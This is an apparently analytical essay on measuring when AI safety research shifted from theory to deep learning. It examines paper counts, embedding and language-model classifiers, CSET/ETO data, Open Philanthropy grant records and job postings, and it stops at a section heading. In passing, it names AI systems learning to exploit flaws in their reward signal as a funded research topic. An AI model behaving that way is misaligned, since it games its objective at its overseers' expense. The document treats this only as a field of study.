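Suppose a field produces 100 preprints every year, and half of them are published in a journal or conference the following year. At the end of any year, the database shows 150 papers for that year: the 100 new preprints and 50 older ones with new dates. Every earlier year shows 100, since it has lost 50 papers to the following year and gained 50 from the previous one. The latest year therefore always appears to have 50% more papers than the year before, and the jump disappears at the next update. Redating papers when they are published can also make a shift from theory to deep learning look later than it was if theory papers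 take longer to be published than machine learning papers, because older theory papers then add to the theory count in later years.

Since the rule inflates the latest year, 2020 should have looked good. Instead the number of technical safety papers fell, at least under the database's main counting rule:

| Technical safety research counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from safety organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
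| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| Figures given with web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

The scope of the last row is unclear. Riedel and Deibel write that including blog posts would make 2020 higher than 2019, then give figures for "such papers". The most natural reading is that 125 and 161 are totals for papers and posts together, but they don't say whether these cover all organisations or only the safety ones. The figures could also be for web content alone, in which case the totals would be 217 and 243 for all organisations, or 198 and 211 for the safety organisations. On every reading, the total rises from 2019 to 2020, by between 7% and 29%. It is unclear how much this increase means, because a blog post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper and Riedel and Deibel describe their selection of posts as "very haphazard".

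They offered several possible explanations without choosing between them. Some 2020 papers may have been missing because researchers hadn't yet reported them to their organisations, and because the review articles that the database drew on could list only older work. The pandemic may also have reduced output, since most of the fall came from conference papers. But research on strategy, forecasting and governance, which they call "meta safety", didn't fall, and its conference papers increased. Neither a general delay nor the pandemic explains why only technical work fell. Another possibility is that researchers really did move, towards meta safety, towards blog posts or away from the safety organisations.

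The table gives some support to that last possibility. Subtracting the first row from the second leaves 19 formal papers from outside the safety organisations in 2019 and 32 in 2020. But coverage of outside work was incomplete, so the increase could come from better searching.

The drop could also be due to chance. If papers arrived independently at a constant rate, the difference between two years with 123 papers in total would have a standard deviation of about 11. The actual difference was 23, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 26 pairs of years. This is suggestive but not overwhelming evidence of a real decline. The fall from 92 to 82 is well within ordinary variation. The drop appeared at several of the largest contributors, including DeepMind and OpenAI, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

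The apparent date of a shift depends heavily on which organisations' papers are counted. A hand-built list can be nearly complete for a fixed set of organisations and still miss a move to places outside it. IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, for example, covers 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It suits a study of what those three companies worked on, but a topic that moved into them from universities would look new.

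### A classifier trained on the bibliography

Kirchner and colleagues extended Riedel and Deibel's 2020 bibliography by hand. Their first chart, which shows a sharp fall in arXiv papers after 2019, is therefore not independent evidence that output fell. For later papers, they relied on two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own additions. They were deliberately cautious about what they added, which kept out irrelevant papers but also made output in recent years look low.

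To check the fall, they needed a way to search arXiv without reading all of it. They used SPECTER, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI that turns a paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Similar papers get similar embeddings. For forum posts, which often have no abstract, they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

They then trained a classifier by logistic regression, a standard method that weights each of the 768 numbers and produces a score between 0 and 100%. The positive examples were the 707 alignment papers from arXiv, and the negative examples were 1,679 arXiv papers that these cited but that weren't in the collection. They trained on 80% of the papers and tested on the rest. They then scored every paper in cs.AI since the category began and kept those above 75%, a cutoff they chose by looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts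 and reading some of the papers. This added 4,621 papers, over six times the original collection, and the fall after 2019 disappeared.

The classifier had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75 on the test papers, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen alignment paper higher than a randomly chosen paper from the negative examples three times in four. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

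That result is mediocre, but the test was hard because papers that alignment researchers cite resemble alignment papers more than most cs.AI papers do. The classifier probably did better on cs.AI as a whole. It also reliably rejected 1,000 quantum physics papers, which was an easy test.

AUC doesn't show how many of the 4,621 papers are really about alignment, because that also depends on how rare alignment papers are. Suppose cs.AI has 10,000 papers in a year and 300 of them are on alignment. A classifier that correctly flags 40% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others, which is possible with an AUC of 0.75, will flag 120 alignment papers and 485 irrelevant ones. Only a fifth of the 605 flagged papers are about alignment. If cs.AI doubles in size while the number of alignment papers stays at 300, the classifier will flag 1,105 papers, an increase of 83% with no growth in alignment research.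 Even if it wrongly flags only 1% of the other papers, the flagged total rises by 46%.

The negative examples may have caused a further bias. Papers are nearly always older than the papers that cite them, so the negatives were probably older on average than the positives. The classifier could have learned to treat recent vocabulary as a sign of alignment research, which would inflate the paper counts for the years in question.

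The classifier gives good reason to doubt that alignment papers on arXiv fell after 2019, particularly since the hand collection had an obvious gap in those years. BellardiaLemonus also found steady growth in arXiv results for "AI Safety", though from small numbers. The classifier gives much weaker support to the finding that arXiv papers rose about as fast as forum posts, because growth in cs.AI could have produced some of that rise. Checking a random sample of flagged papers from each year by hand would show how much.

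The search also covered only cs.AI. Kirchner and colleagues reported that most alignment papers on arXiv were in that category, but they based this on papers they had already found. Their own paper's primary category is cs.CY.

#### Theory on the forum, applied work on arXiv

They also used the embeddings to form their five topic groups. A program compressed each article's 768 numbers to two, and the clustering method k-means then divided the articles. To name the groups, they looked at who had written the most in each and what those people usually worked on.

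| Group | Articles | Where it mostly appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Alignment Forum |
| AI governance | 383 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment (systems such as language models) | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment (mostly reinforcement learning) | 567 | arXiv |

A count restricted to arXiv would therefore give more weight to work on trained systems from the start, and would probably date the turn to deep learning earlier than a count of forum posts would. The split may be somewhat exaggerated, because forum posts and abstracts are written differently, and Kirchner and colleagues warned that such differences in format could bias the embeddings. Some articles may have been grouped by writing style rather than subject. The groups also add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the total number of forum posts and arXiv papers in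 the collection, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

A few prolific authors can skew these counts too. The five most prolific writers in alignment foundations had 444 articles between them, up to 45% of the group's articles (less if they co-wrote some). In tool alignment, the top five accounted for at most 13%. If two or three of the leading theorists had stopped posting, the share of theory would have dropped noticeably, even if everyone else had kept posting as before.

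### A language model as the reader

An embedding-based classifier compares a paper with earlier examples. A language model can read the whole text and apply a definition written in plain English, perhaps even Riedel and Deibel's question about why someone wrote the paper.

In 2026 a newcomer to AI safety built a database this way with Claude, Anthropic's language model. Claude first searched for as many AI safety papers as it could find, and for existing lists of them, which gave about 350 "seeds". About 8,000 papers cited at least three seeds and became candidates. Claude confidently classed roughly 3,000 of these as AI safety papers, then read, summarised and tagged each one. The database covers papers since 2020 and held close to 4,000 at its launch.

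Claude may have read the papers very well, but it read only those that passed the citation rule. A paper can normally cite only work that already exists, so early papers had fewer seeds to cite. Suppose the 350 seeds are spread evenly over six years, and a typical safety paper has a 1% chance of citing each seed that exists when it's written. After one year there are about 58 seeds, and a new paper has a 2% chance of citing at least three. After six years, with all 350 seeds, the chance is 68%. Real citations aren't independent like this, and the seeds may include older work, but the rule clearly favours later papers and could by itself produce a steep rise in the number of AI safety papers counted. The newcomer acknowledged that the database favours recent papers and is probably missing some from 2020 and 2021.

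The seeds also affect which topics appear. Work that cites a separate literature, as agent foundations often does, is less likely to reach three seeds. Papers without an arXiv version are also underrepresented. A commenter suggested adding Distill, an online journal that published early interpretability research, and the newcomer found that the database seemed to have nothing from it. Kirchner and colleagues had collected 49 articles there. Omitting early interpretability work makes the topic's rise look later than it was. The database also begins in 2020, so it can't date a shift that started in 2017.

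The announcement of the database doesn't compare Claude's decisions with those of human readers. Maganur and Kejriwal made this kind of comparison on an easier task. They had language models classify papers' author teams as academic, industrial or mixed, then verified 100 records by hand. Three models got between 86% and 91% right. They went through six versions of the instructions and found that the results were very sensitive to the wording.

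Changing models partway through is also a risk. To save money, the newcomer switched to a cheaper model while the Claude database was being compiled, so Sonnet 4.6 did about 70% of the reading and Opus 4.6 did the other 30%. As with two people sorting posts, this does little harm if each model read papers from every year. It is safest to use a single model with fixed instructions, and to reread the whole archive after changing either.

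### Counts from a map of science

The largest counts come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, and its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Both use a collection that merges several databases of scientific literature, so their counts aren't limited to arXiv.

In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (getting a system to learn what people want). They used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters according to who cites whom. With a keyword search, they found 42 clusters in which at least half the papers were about AI and at least 5% used terms such as "adversarial example", "inverse reinforcement learning" or "corrigibility". They read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then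 read titles and abstracts from a random sample of papers in each remaining cluster and dropped the clusters where less than 40% of the sample seemed relevant, which left eight clusters containing 15,197 papers.

Counting whole clusters includes papers that use none of the keywords, but also irrelevant ones. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated share of relevant papers gives roughly 12,500 relevant papers. This figure is still uncertain, since the brief gives one cluster's share as 81% in the main text and 56% in an appendix.

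The robustness clusters had almost no papers before 2014, began to grow around 2015 and took off around 2017. Interpretability grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s, while reward learning rose more steadily from an earlier start. The robustness clusters consist largely of work on adversarial examples, a topic within deep learning that took off after two papers on neural networks in 2014 and 2015. Those clusters contained no earlier body of theory for researchers to turn away from, so the five years between the ImageNet result in 2012 and the growth in 2017 shouldn't be reported as a lag in such a shift.

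The cluster closest to alignment as the field's founders understood it contained Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a good deal of futurism. Toner and Acharya described it separately from the eight because it wasn't mainly technical, and estimated that 41% of its 1,268 papers were relevant. It had grown steadily since 2010.

Clusters can also change over time. The Map of Science had a major update in August 2021, before the brief came out, and the eight clusters no longer exist in their original form. Each has a close match in the new map, but an analyst who repeats the count will get somewhat different papers, including for past years.

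ETO classifies individual papers instead. CSET staff labelled a set of articles using a written definition. ETO combined simple rules, each at least 74% precise, to label many more, and trained a classifier on those. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, with 315% growth over the period.

That is about twice Toner and Acharya's total, although it covers fewer years. Much of the difference comes from ETO's definition, which includes bias in AI systems and the testing of deployed systems. The definition also makes theoretical work less likely to be counted. It excludes research agendas, and papers that mainly reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. Much of agent foundations consists of such work. Alignment researchers' turn to deep learning could therefore be nearly invisible in ETO's data, because the data never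 included the work they turned away from.

ETO mentions the year of publication as one of the signals for telling safety papers from others. This is reasonable for estimating the size of the field, because a paper from 2021 is more likely to be about AI safety than one from 2001. But using the year to date a shift is circular, because if the rules favour recent papers, some of the 315% growth comes from the rules. ETO doesn't say how much weight the year carries, so the size of the effect is unknown.

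The two projects also differ on safety's share of AI research, which Toner and Acharya put below 1% and ETO puts at 2%. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found another trend in accepted papers at three large machine learning conferences, where safety's share rose more than 25-fold from 2019 to 2026.

Safety's share of AI research is hard to measure partly because there is no settled count of AI papers. Schoeberl and colleagues compared four ways of finding AI research among 72 million publications: a keyword search, an automatic subject classification, a classifier trained on arXiv's categories and the Map of Science. Together, the methods selected 5 million distinct papers, but all four agreed on only about 595,000, or 12%. Individual methods selected between 1.7 million and 2.7 million papers, so the choice of denominator alone could change safety's share by a factor of about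 1.6.

They also tested the methods on papers from leading AI conferences, nearly all of which ought to count as AI:

| Method | Share of conference papers found |
|---|---|
| Automatic subject classification | 44% |
| Keyword search | 50% |
| Map of Science clusters | 76% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv categories | 81% |

CSET's hand-compiled list of 104 English keywords still missed half of the relevant papers. AI papers are easier to identify than alignment papers because arXiv's authors and editors have already labelled hundreds of thousands of examples.

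### When a classifier's errors change over time

A classifier, like a keyword search, can give a false date when its error rates change. Let $s$ be the true share of alignment papers that use deep learning, $R$ the classifier's recall, and $f$ the fraction of other papers that it wrongly labels as deep learning. The measured share is

$$q = sR + (1-s)f$$

With constant $R$ and $f$, a change in $s$ merely looks smaller than it is.

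Suppose the true share of deep learning papers is 30% in every year from 2017 to 2022, and somebody trains the classifier on papers from 2021. It recognises only half of the deep learning papers from 2017, because researchers then described their methods in different terms. It recognises more as the vocabulary approaches that of 2021. Meanwhile, theorists start to mention language models in their abstracts to explain why their work matters, so the classifier mislabels more theory papers as deep learning.

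| Year | True share | Recognised ($R$) | Wrongly labelled ($f$) | Measured share ($q$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 30% | 50% | 5% | 18.5% |
| 2018 | 30% | 55% | 5% | 20% |
| 2019 | 30% | 60% | 5% | 21.5% |
| 2020 | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| 2021 | 30% | 90% | 15% | 37.5% |
| 2022 | 30% | 90% | 15% | 37.5% |

The measured share doubles, with its biggest jump between 2019 and 2020. An analyst would probably date the shift to 2020 and attribute it to GPT-3, even though only the way people wrote abstracts had changed. Testing the classifier only on papers from 2021 wouldn't reveal the problem, because the classifier works well on those.

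With separate error rates for each year, the formula can be turned round to recover the true share:

$$s = \frac{q-f}{R-f}$$

For 2020 this gives (0.31 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), which is 30%. The error rates are hard to estimate. If somebody reads 100 random papers from 2020, only about 30 will be on deep learning, and an estimate of $R$ from 30 papers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. An estimate of 73% instead of 80% would put the true share at 33%. That is accurate enough to expose a false doubling, but not to detect a real change of two or three points. Checking 100 papers for each of the six years would also mean reading 600, not far short of the 707 arXiv papers that Kirchner and colleagues started with.

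## What grant records can and cannot date

A funder makes few enough grants that one person can read every entry, without the classifiers and samples that papers require. Each grant also has an amount, which shows how much the funder was willing to spend on a topic. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has the largest public record of AI safety grants. The record dates the funder's decisions to within a few months, but it is much weaker evidence of when researchers changed what they worked on.

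### What a record contains

Each record in Open Philanthropy's online list had a title, a recipient, a focus area, an amount and a date. Most grants also had a page with a few sentences of description. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Mila, a Canadian AI institute, $2,000,000 over two years for "research on AI safety". An outsider can't tell from this whether Mila's researchers would study neural networks, idealised agents or something else.

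Coefficient Giving's grant records give the month of each award but not the application date, and they omit rejected proposals. The funder awards over 99.5% of the grants it conditionally approves, so nearly all refusals happen before that stage, out of public view. If proposals on a topic doubled while the funder kept approving the same number, the number of recorded grants would not change. Even a full list of proposals would partly reflect whom staff chose to approach, since they find most grantees themselves and only occasionally run open calls.

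General support is even harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy gave the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, $6,000,000 to spend at its president's discretion. The grant description names the centre that received the money, but many general support grants lack this detail. The Center for AI Safety received $1,866,559 as an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year of operations as the funder withdrew, but in data showing only dollar amounts, this payment would look like new interest.

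Some grants are never published, and *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, Open Philanthropy's older statement of its rules, gives safety, privacy and political opposition as reasons. Policy grants are probably more likely to be missing because of political opposition, which would make technical research look like a larger share of the total than it was. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most individual recipients, and it removed some names from older pages.

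### Focus areas and the 2025 renaming

Searching for AI safety grants only under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" misses some of them. ARENA, a programme that teaches machine learning engineering to people who want to work on alignment, received about $1 million under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". In 2022, the website's list of focus areas did not include that label and instead had "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". An analyst who wants to include training programmes in the series has to search under both labels.

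According to *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), when Coefficient Giving took its new name in November 2025, its programmes became funds that other donors could join, and each fund got its own list of grants in place of one central database. Coefficient Giving had stopped writing summaries for most grants in mid-2025, so later entries may give analysts less information for sorting grants by topic.

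The old database was already missing a growing share of the organisation's funding. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, chief executive Alexander Berger (2025) warned that it gave "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work because it generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. These other donors supplied about 15% of the funds that the organisation raised or directed in 2024. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), total giving rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion, while money from other donors more than doubled. These figures suggest that other donors' share had reached about a fifth.

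If the new lists include these donors' money, as a shared fund suggests, a series that joins the old database to the new lists will show a rise that comes partly from the change in what is counted. Ending the series in mid-2025 or using only Good Ventures' money throughout is safer. The second option is easier because Good Ventures kept a downloadable parallel database with award dates.

### From a list to a series

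After choosing the focus areas, the analyst sorts the grants by research agenda. This requires more information than the file that visitors could download. The copy in DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* lists only each grant's title, organisation, focus area, amount and date, with no description. General support needs its own category. If the analyst assigned it by the recipient's reputation, grants to an organisation known for theory would stay under "theory" even if the organisation had moved to machine learning, which would hide the shift that the analyst wants to date.

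The analyst must then choose between counting grants and adding up dollars, and decide what to do with grants that last several years. A dollar series can place the whole sum in the month of the award or spread it evenly over the term:

$$D_t = \sum_{g:\; m_g \le t < m_g + L_g} \frac{A_g}{L_g}$$

Here $D_t$ is the money available in month $t$. Grant $g$ is worth $A_g$, starts in month $m_g$ and lasts $L_g$ months, and the sum covers every grant running in month $t$.

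Suppose a funder makes 20 one-year grants of $200,000 every year, ten for deep learning and ten for theory. In the second year it also gives one deep learning laboratory $6 million over three years. All grants start in January. Deep learning's share then looks like this:

| Year | Share of grants | Share of dollars, by award date | Share of dollars, spread over the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
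| 2 | 52% | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The large grant hardly affects the share of grants, but it raises the share of dollars to 80% for a year. Spreading it out replaces the spike with three years at 67%, which could look like a lasting shift even though it comes from a single decision. Spread dollars better reflect what researchers had money to do in a given year, but award dates are better for dating the funder's decision. Removing the largest grant from either dollar series is a useful check on whether the shift depends on it.

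### Two analyses of the database

In 2022 one analyst fitted straight lines to data on 107 of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, as part of a paid work trial at the research group Epoch. Annual totals from 2015 to 2021, adjusted for inflation, rose by about $9 million a year. The line accounted for about 42% of the variation between years. If there were no real trend, one at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in nine (p = 0.114). The standard error was $4.9 million, which with only seven annual totals gives a 95% interval from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million. The size of individual grants showed no clear trend.

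A commenter pointed out that the grant sizes didn't seem to follow a normal distribution. The analyst tested this and agreed, but found that they could well be lognormal, with many small grants and a few very large ones. A year's total then depends heavily on whether it includes one of the very large grants. A straight-line fit can also show growth but can't date a shift, because it has no turning point.

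A more basic problem was that only three grants in the downloadable file had the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", although the website listed far more. The analyst treated the website as correct. Anyone who relied on the file alone would have concluded that Open Philanthropy hardly funded AI safety.

Barnes (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, took grants from the same focus area, excluded those for policy and sorted the rest by research agenda, mostly from their titles. Barnes spent a few hours on this and warned that there were certainly errors. Technical safety grants totaled $28 million in 2024, and 68% of that went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do and how they behave. Most of those grants were related to a single call for proposals on benchmarks for language models.

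Excluding evaluations, the total fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. Barnes worried that the funder was paying to measure dangerous systems rather than to make them safe.

The amount for evaluations is well supported. It comes to about $19 million for part of the year (68% of $28 million), and Berger put the full year's spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million. The 2022 peak is less certain. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, estimated in *New roles on my team* (2023) that it had recommended about $25 million in technical safety grants in 2022. Barnes's figure is about two and a half times as large, even without evaluations. Much of the gap may come from Barnes's broader definition, which includes field building, such as training programmes, and anything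 else that wasn't policy. By Cotra's narrower estimate, 2022 would look much less like a peak.

### How many people made the grants

Every grant needs somebody to investigate it, and for years very few people at Open Philanthropy investigated technical safety grants. Cotra recalled roughly who they were:

| Period | Who handled technical safety grants |
|---|---|
| At first | Daniel Dewey |
| By about 2019 | Dewey and Catherine Olsson |
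| By 2020–2021 | Nick Beckstead, Dewey and Olsson, with Asya Bergal half-time |
| After the first three left in 2021 | Holden Karnofsky for larger grants and Bergal for smaller ones, with nobody in overall charge |
| From late 2022 | Cotra |

Cotra began in October or November 2022 and was soon working full-time on rescue grants for projects that had lost their funding when FTX collapsed. More normal grantmaking resumed only around late January 2023. Grants from those months therefore reflect another funder's failure as well as Open Philanthropy's priorities. In October 2023, Cotra was trying to hire and thought that with more staff the team could readily give at least twice as much.

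A dip or rise in the number of grants between 2021 and 2023 could reflect a change in how many staff were available to make them. But staffing doesn't determine the dollar total. Cotra noted that technical giving in 2022 and 2023 was considerably higher than in the several years before, despite fewer staff. A short-handed team can still make large grants to organisations it already knows, but it has less time to look into many small, unfamiliar projects. Staff shortages might therefore affect the number and variety of grants more than their total value.

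Peter Favaloro, another Open Philanthropy grantmaker, also wrote that technical grantmaking had been "too bottlenecked" for a year or two, partly because the organisation struggled to hire technical grantmakers. But when staff looked for opportunities they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to fund. A shortage of grantmakers and a shortage of good proposals would look the same in the database.

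Favaloro was setting up a new team at the time. Open Philanthropy then announced a call for technical safety research in 21 areas, open until 15 April 2025. It planned to spend roughly $40 million on the call over five months, more than Barnes's total for technical safety in 2024. The resulting jump in grants dates the new team's arrival at least as much as any change in what researchers wanted to do. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the funder admitted that it had been "slow to act" on the view that progress in AI was making technical safety work more valuable, and said it was now catching up.

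Measuring each topic's share of grants helps a little with staff shortages, because a shortage that cuts grants on every topic by the same proportion leaves the shares unchanged. But new grantmakers bring their own interests, so analysts should mark staff changes on the chart and be wary of any shift that coincides with one.

### The 2021 request for proposals

Because staff find most grantees themselves, an award usually leaves no public sign of when the funder became interested. An open call does. On 28 October 2021, Open Philanthropy asked for alignment projects "working with deep learning systems", a date recorded in abergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal is Asya Bergal's username). Open Philanthropy explained that the call concerned scenarios in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. It offered up to $1 million over as much as two years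 for projects in four areas:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as systems that learn to exploit flaws in their reward signal
- better ways to train systems with human feedback
- interpretability, here meaning the study of how neural networks work internally
- truthful and honest AI

The call is an unusually clear statement of intent, and the steps that followed are easy to date:

| Step | Date |
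|---|---|
| Call published | 28 October 2021 |
| Proposals due | 10 January 2022 |
| Applicants told whether they had passed the first stage | by late February 2022 (planned) |
| Final decisions | by late March 2022 (planned) |
| Award date in the database | April 2022 |

The grants came five to six months after the call. The call itself came about 17 months after the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, and the awards about 23 months after the paper. Even the call is a late sign of intent, because Beckstead had started work on it before leaving in 2021, and five people are credited on the documents that set out the four areas. The call is evidence that the funder wanted this kind of work by October 2021, but not of when that interest began.

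Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* is a single record that originally gave a total of $14,459,002 and named 24 recipients, mostly university researchers. A series that counts grants would count these 24 decisions as one. Barnes probably counted the record outside evaluations, in which case it made up about a quarter of the $62.1 million for 2022. One recipient, David Bau of Northeastern University, later received $562,128 for interpretability research, listed in a separate record. A search by organisation would find only this later grant and date his funding too late.

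The record also changed after publication:

| Version | Amount | Recipients named |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $14,459,002 | 24 |
| Updated March 2024 | $15,700,072 | 23 |
| Updated May 2025 | $16,604,737 | 24 |

The middle figures come from Open Philanthropy's later version of the page and the last from Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. The total grew by $2.1 million, or 15%, but the award date remained April 2022. Any money the funder added later therefore counts towards April 2022, so analysts who download the data three years apart will get different totals for that month. Four people listed without an institution are missing from the second version. This fits the 2023 rule on naming individuals, so it doesn't mean that they lost their funding.

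These grants can't show that researchers preferred deep learning, because the call was open only to deep learning projects. A list of all applicants would be more informative, especially if it included their previous work. The grants may have helped alignment researchers take up deep learning or drawn deep learning researchers into alignment, and a dollar series would look the same in either case.

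### From grant to paper

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, linked grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) to papers that acknowledged them. Publication output usually peaked around two to four years after a grant began, and the pattern was very similar for grants from 2011, 2015 and 2020.

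For grants that began in 2011, they could follow papers for 14 years. They worked out what proportion of grants had produced at least half of their eventual papers early on:

| Funder | Within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | about 35% of grants | about half |
| NIH | about 25% of grants | about a third |

The spread is wide. A paper that appears within a year of a grant probably reports work on the topic that began before the grant. Grants with only one or two papers reach the halfway mark with their first, so the table may make the typical project look faster than it is.

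In *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, Heyard and Hottenrott (2020) compared successful applicants to the Swiss National Science Foundation with similar researchers whose proposals had failed, using 20,476 applications from 2005 to 2019. They found that a grant led to about one extra article in each of the following three years. Their main model assumes a one-year delay before any effect because they thought an immediate effect unlikely, so the delay is not one of their findings.

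If the American pattern held for the April 2022 grants, their papers would have peaked between 2024 and 2026. That is plausible for a professor who has to recruit a doctoral student first. But alignment papers may come sooner, because the grants from the call lasted at most two years and machine learning researchers usually post preprints. When a paper had both a preprint and a published version, Qian and colleagues kept only the published one, so the delay they measured includes the wait for publication.

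General support fits the pattern even less well. It often pays for people who are already at work, so a paper may appear the month after the award and might have appeared without it. Moving the whole dollar series forward by three years would be a mistake. For the 2022 grants, it would be better to find papers in which the named recipients acknowledge the funding and record the date of each paper's first preprint. The sample would be small, but it would at least measure the delay in the right field. Testing whether grants lead papers at all would require a separate comparison of the two series over many years.

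### Other funders

Open Philanthropy's choices have mattered so much because few others gave on the same scale. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compiled rough estimates for the main philanthropic funders, some of which overlap:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Number of grants | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | not given | $350 million |
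| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | not given | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about three-quarters of the 2025 money in this table, but it made slightly fewer grants than Manifund, an open funding platform that gave 1.5% as much. Coefficient Giving's average grant was about $1.8 million and Manifund's about $26,000. A combined series would therefore mostly follow Coefficient Giving if it counted dollars, but would give Manifund slightly more weight than Coefficient Giving if it counted grants.

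The funders also have different priorities. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Macroscopic's interests include the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, while Schmidt Sciences concentrates on academic research. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gives priority to restrictions on AI, including speed limits and off-switches. If the 2026 estimates are right, Coefficient Giving's share of the money in the table will fall below three-fifths. A topic's share of all philanthropic grants could then rise because a funder that favours it has grown, even if no funder's priorities have changed.

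An analyst can make a separate series for each funder and check whether a shift appears in more than one. Even combined, grant records from several funders omit the safety research that AI companies pay for themselves, since a company can move its own staff to a new topic without awarding a grant.

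## Job postings, hiring announcements and staff counts

AI companies that fund their own safety research leave no grant records for it, but they still have to hire. A job posting records the skills an employer plans to hire for, usually before the work begins. If organisations that once wanted people who could prove theorems start looking for people who can train neural networks, their postings should change before their papers do. Postings could therefore be one of the earliest signs of the turn to deep learning. However, some hiring plans fail, and a posting doesn't show whether anyone ever did the job.

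### From advertisements to a series

Job postings can be collected from employers' careers pages, hiring posts on forums, and job boards such as the one run by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Employers rewrite and delete careers pages, so an analyst needs old copies from the Internet Archive, which saves web pages at irregular intervals. These copies only narrow the posting date to a range. If the January copy lacks an advertisement and the next copy, from September, has it, the employer could have posted it at any time in those eight months. Pages the Archive never saved are missing altogether. The gaps are probably worst for small organisations and early years, which would make postings seem to grow faster than they did.

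The same opening often appears in several places. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) advertised an eight-week AI governance fellowship at MIRI, to run in early 2026. *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship*, a copy on an effective altruism opportunities board, gives a deadline of 1 July 2026, which is inconsistent with a programme in early 2026. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Research Fellow, Technical Governance Team* lists the same fellowship as a full-time role with rolling applications. Counting each listing separately would give three openings instead of one. An analyst should merge entries with the same employer and nearly the same text, but keep genuine repeats, such as ARC's second advertisement in 2023.

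The merged entry should use the earliest date on which anyone posted the advertisement, which may differ from the date a database found it. For example, Jobera's *Technical Governance Researcher* (2025), an aggregator's copy of another MIRI advertisement, has a posting date of 12 September 2025 but a "first seen" date of 17 May 2026.

Standing advertisements are harder to date. MIRI's *ML Living Library Opening* advertised for somebody to read every interesting machine learning paper and brief the staff. It has a closing notice from January 2021 but no opening date. It names Buck Shlegeris as the contact, and he started recruiting for MIRI in late 2017, so the advertisement is probably no older than that, unless MIRI changed the contact later. *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022), a permanent invitation to engineers from the safety research non-profit FAR AI, dates from April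 2022. But one of its sample projects is about "prompt injections", a term that people began using in September 2022. Somebody has evidently updated the text, so it is not reliable evidence of what FAR AI wanted in April.

The last step is to code the skills each posting asks for. Job titles are a poor guide. According to Work Shift's *Job Postings Aren't Jobs*, four programs that assign detailed occupation codes from titles were right only 30% to 49% of the time. The full text is better, though fewer than 200 of the roughly 1,000 words in a typical advertisement are about skills. A simple way to track the shift to deep learning would be to record, separately for proof-based mathematics and machine learning engineering, whether the employer requires the skill, prefers it or doesn't mention it.

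Some advertisements are hard to classify. In December 2015 the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, sought a researcher in technical AI safety and encouraged people with a very strong "machine learning or mathematics background" to apply. Two coders could easily classify this differently, so the scheme needs an "either" category. The date comes from a copy on a mailing list, Future of Humanity Institute's *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI*, and an Oxford ethics blog also carried the text, so duplicates can be useful. The institute was already interested in machine learning skills some weeks before the public heard about AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui.

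### What MIRI asked for between 2014 and 2018

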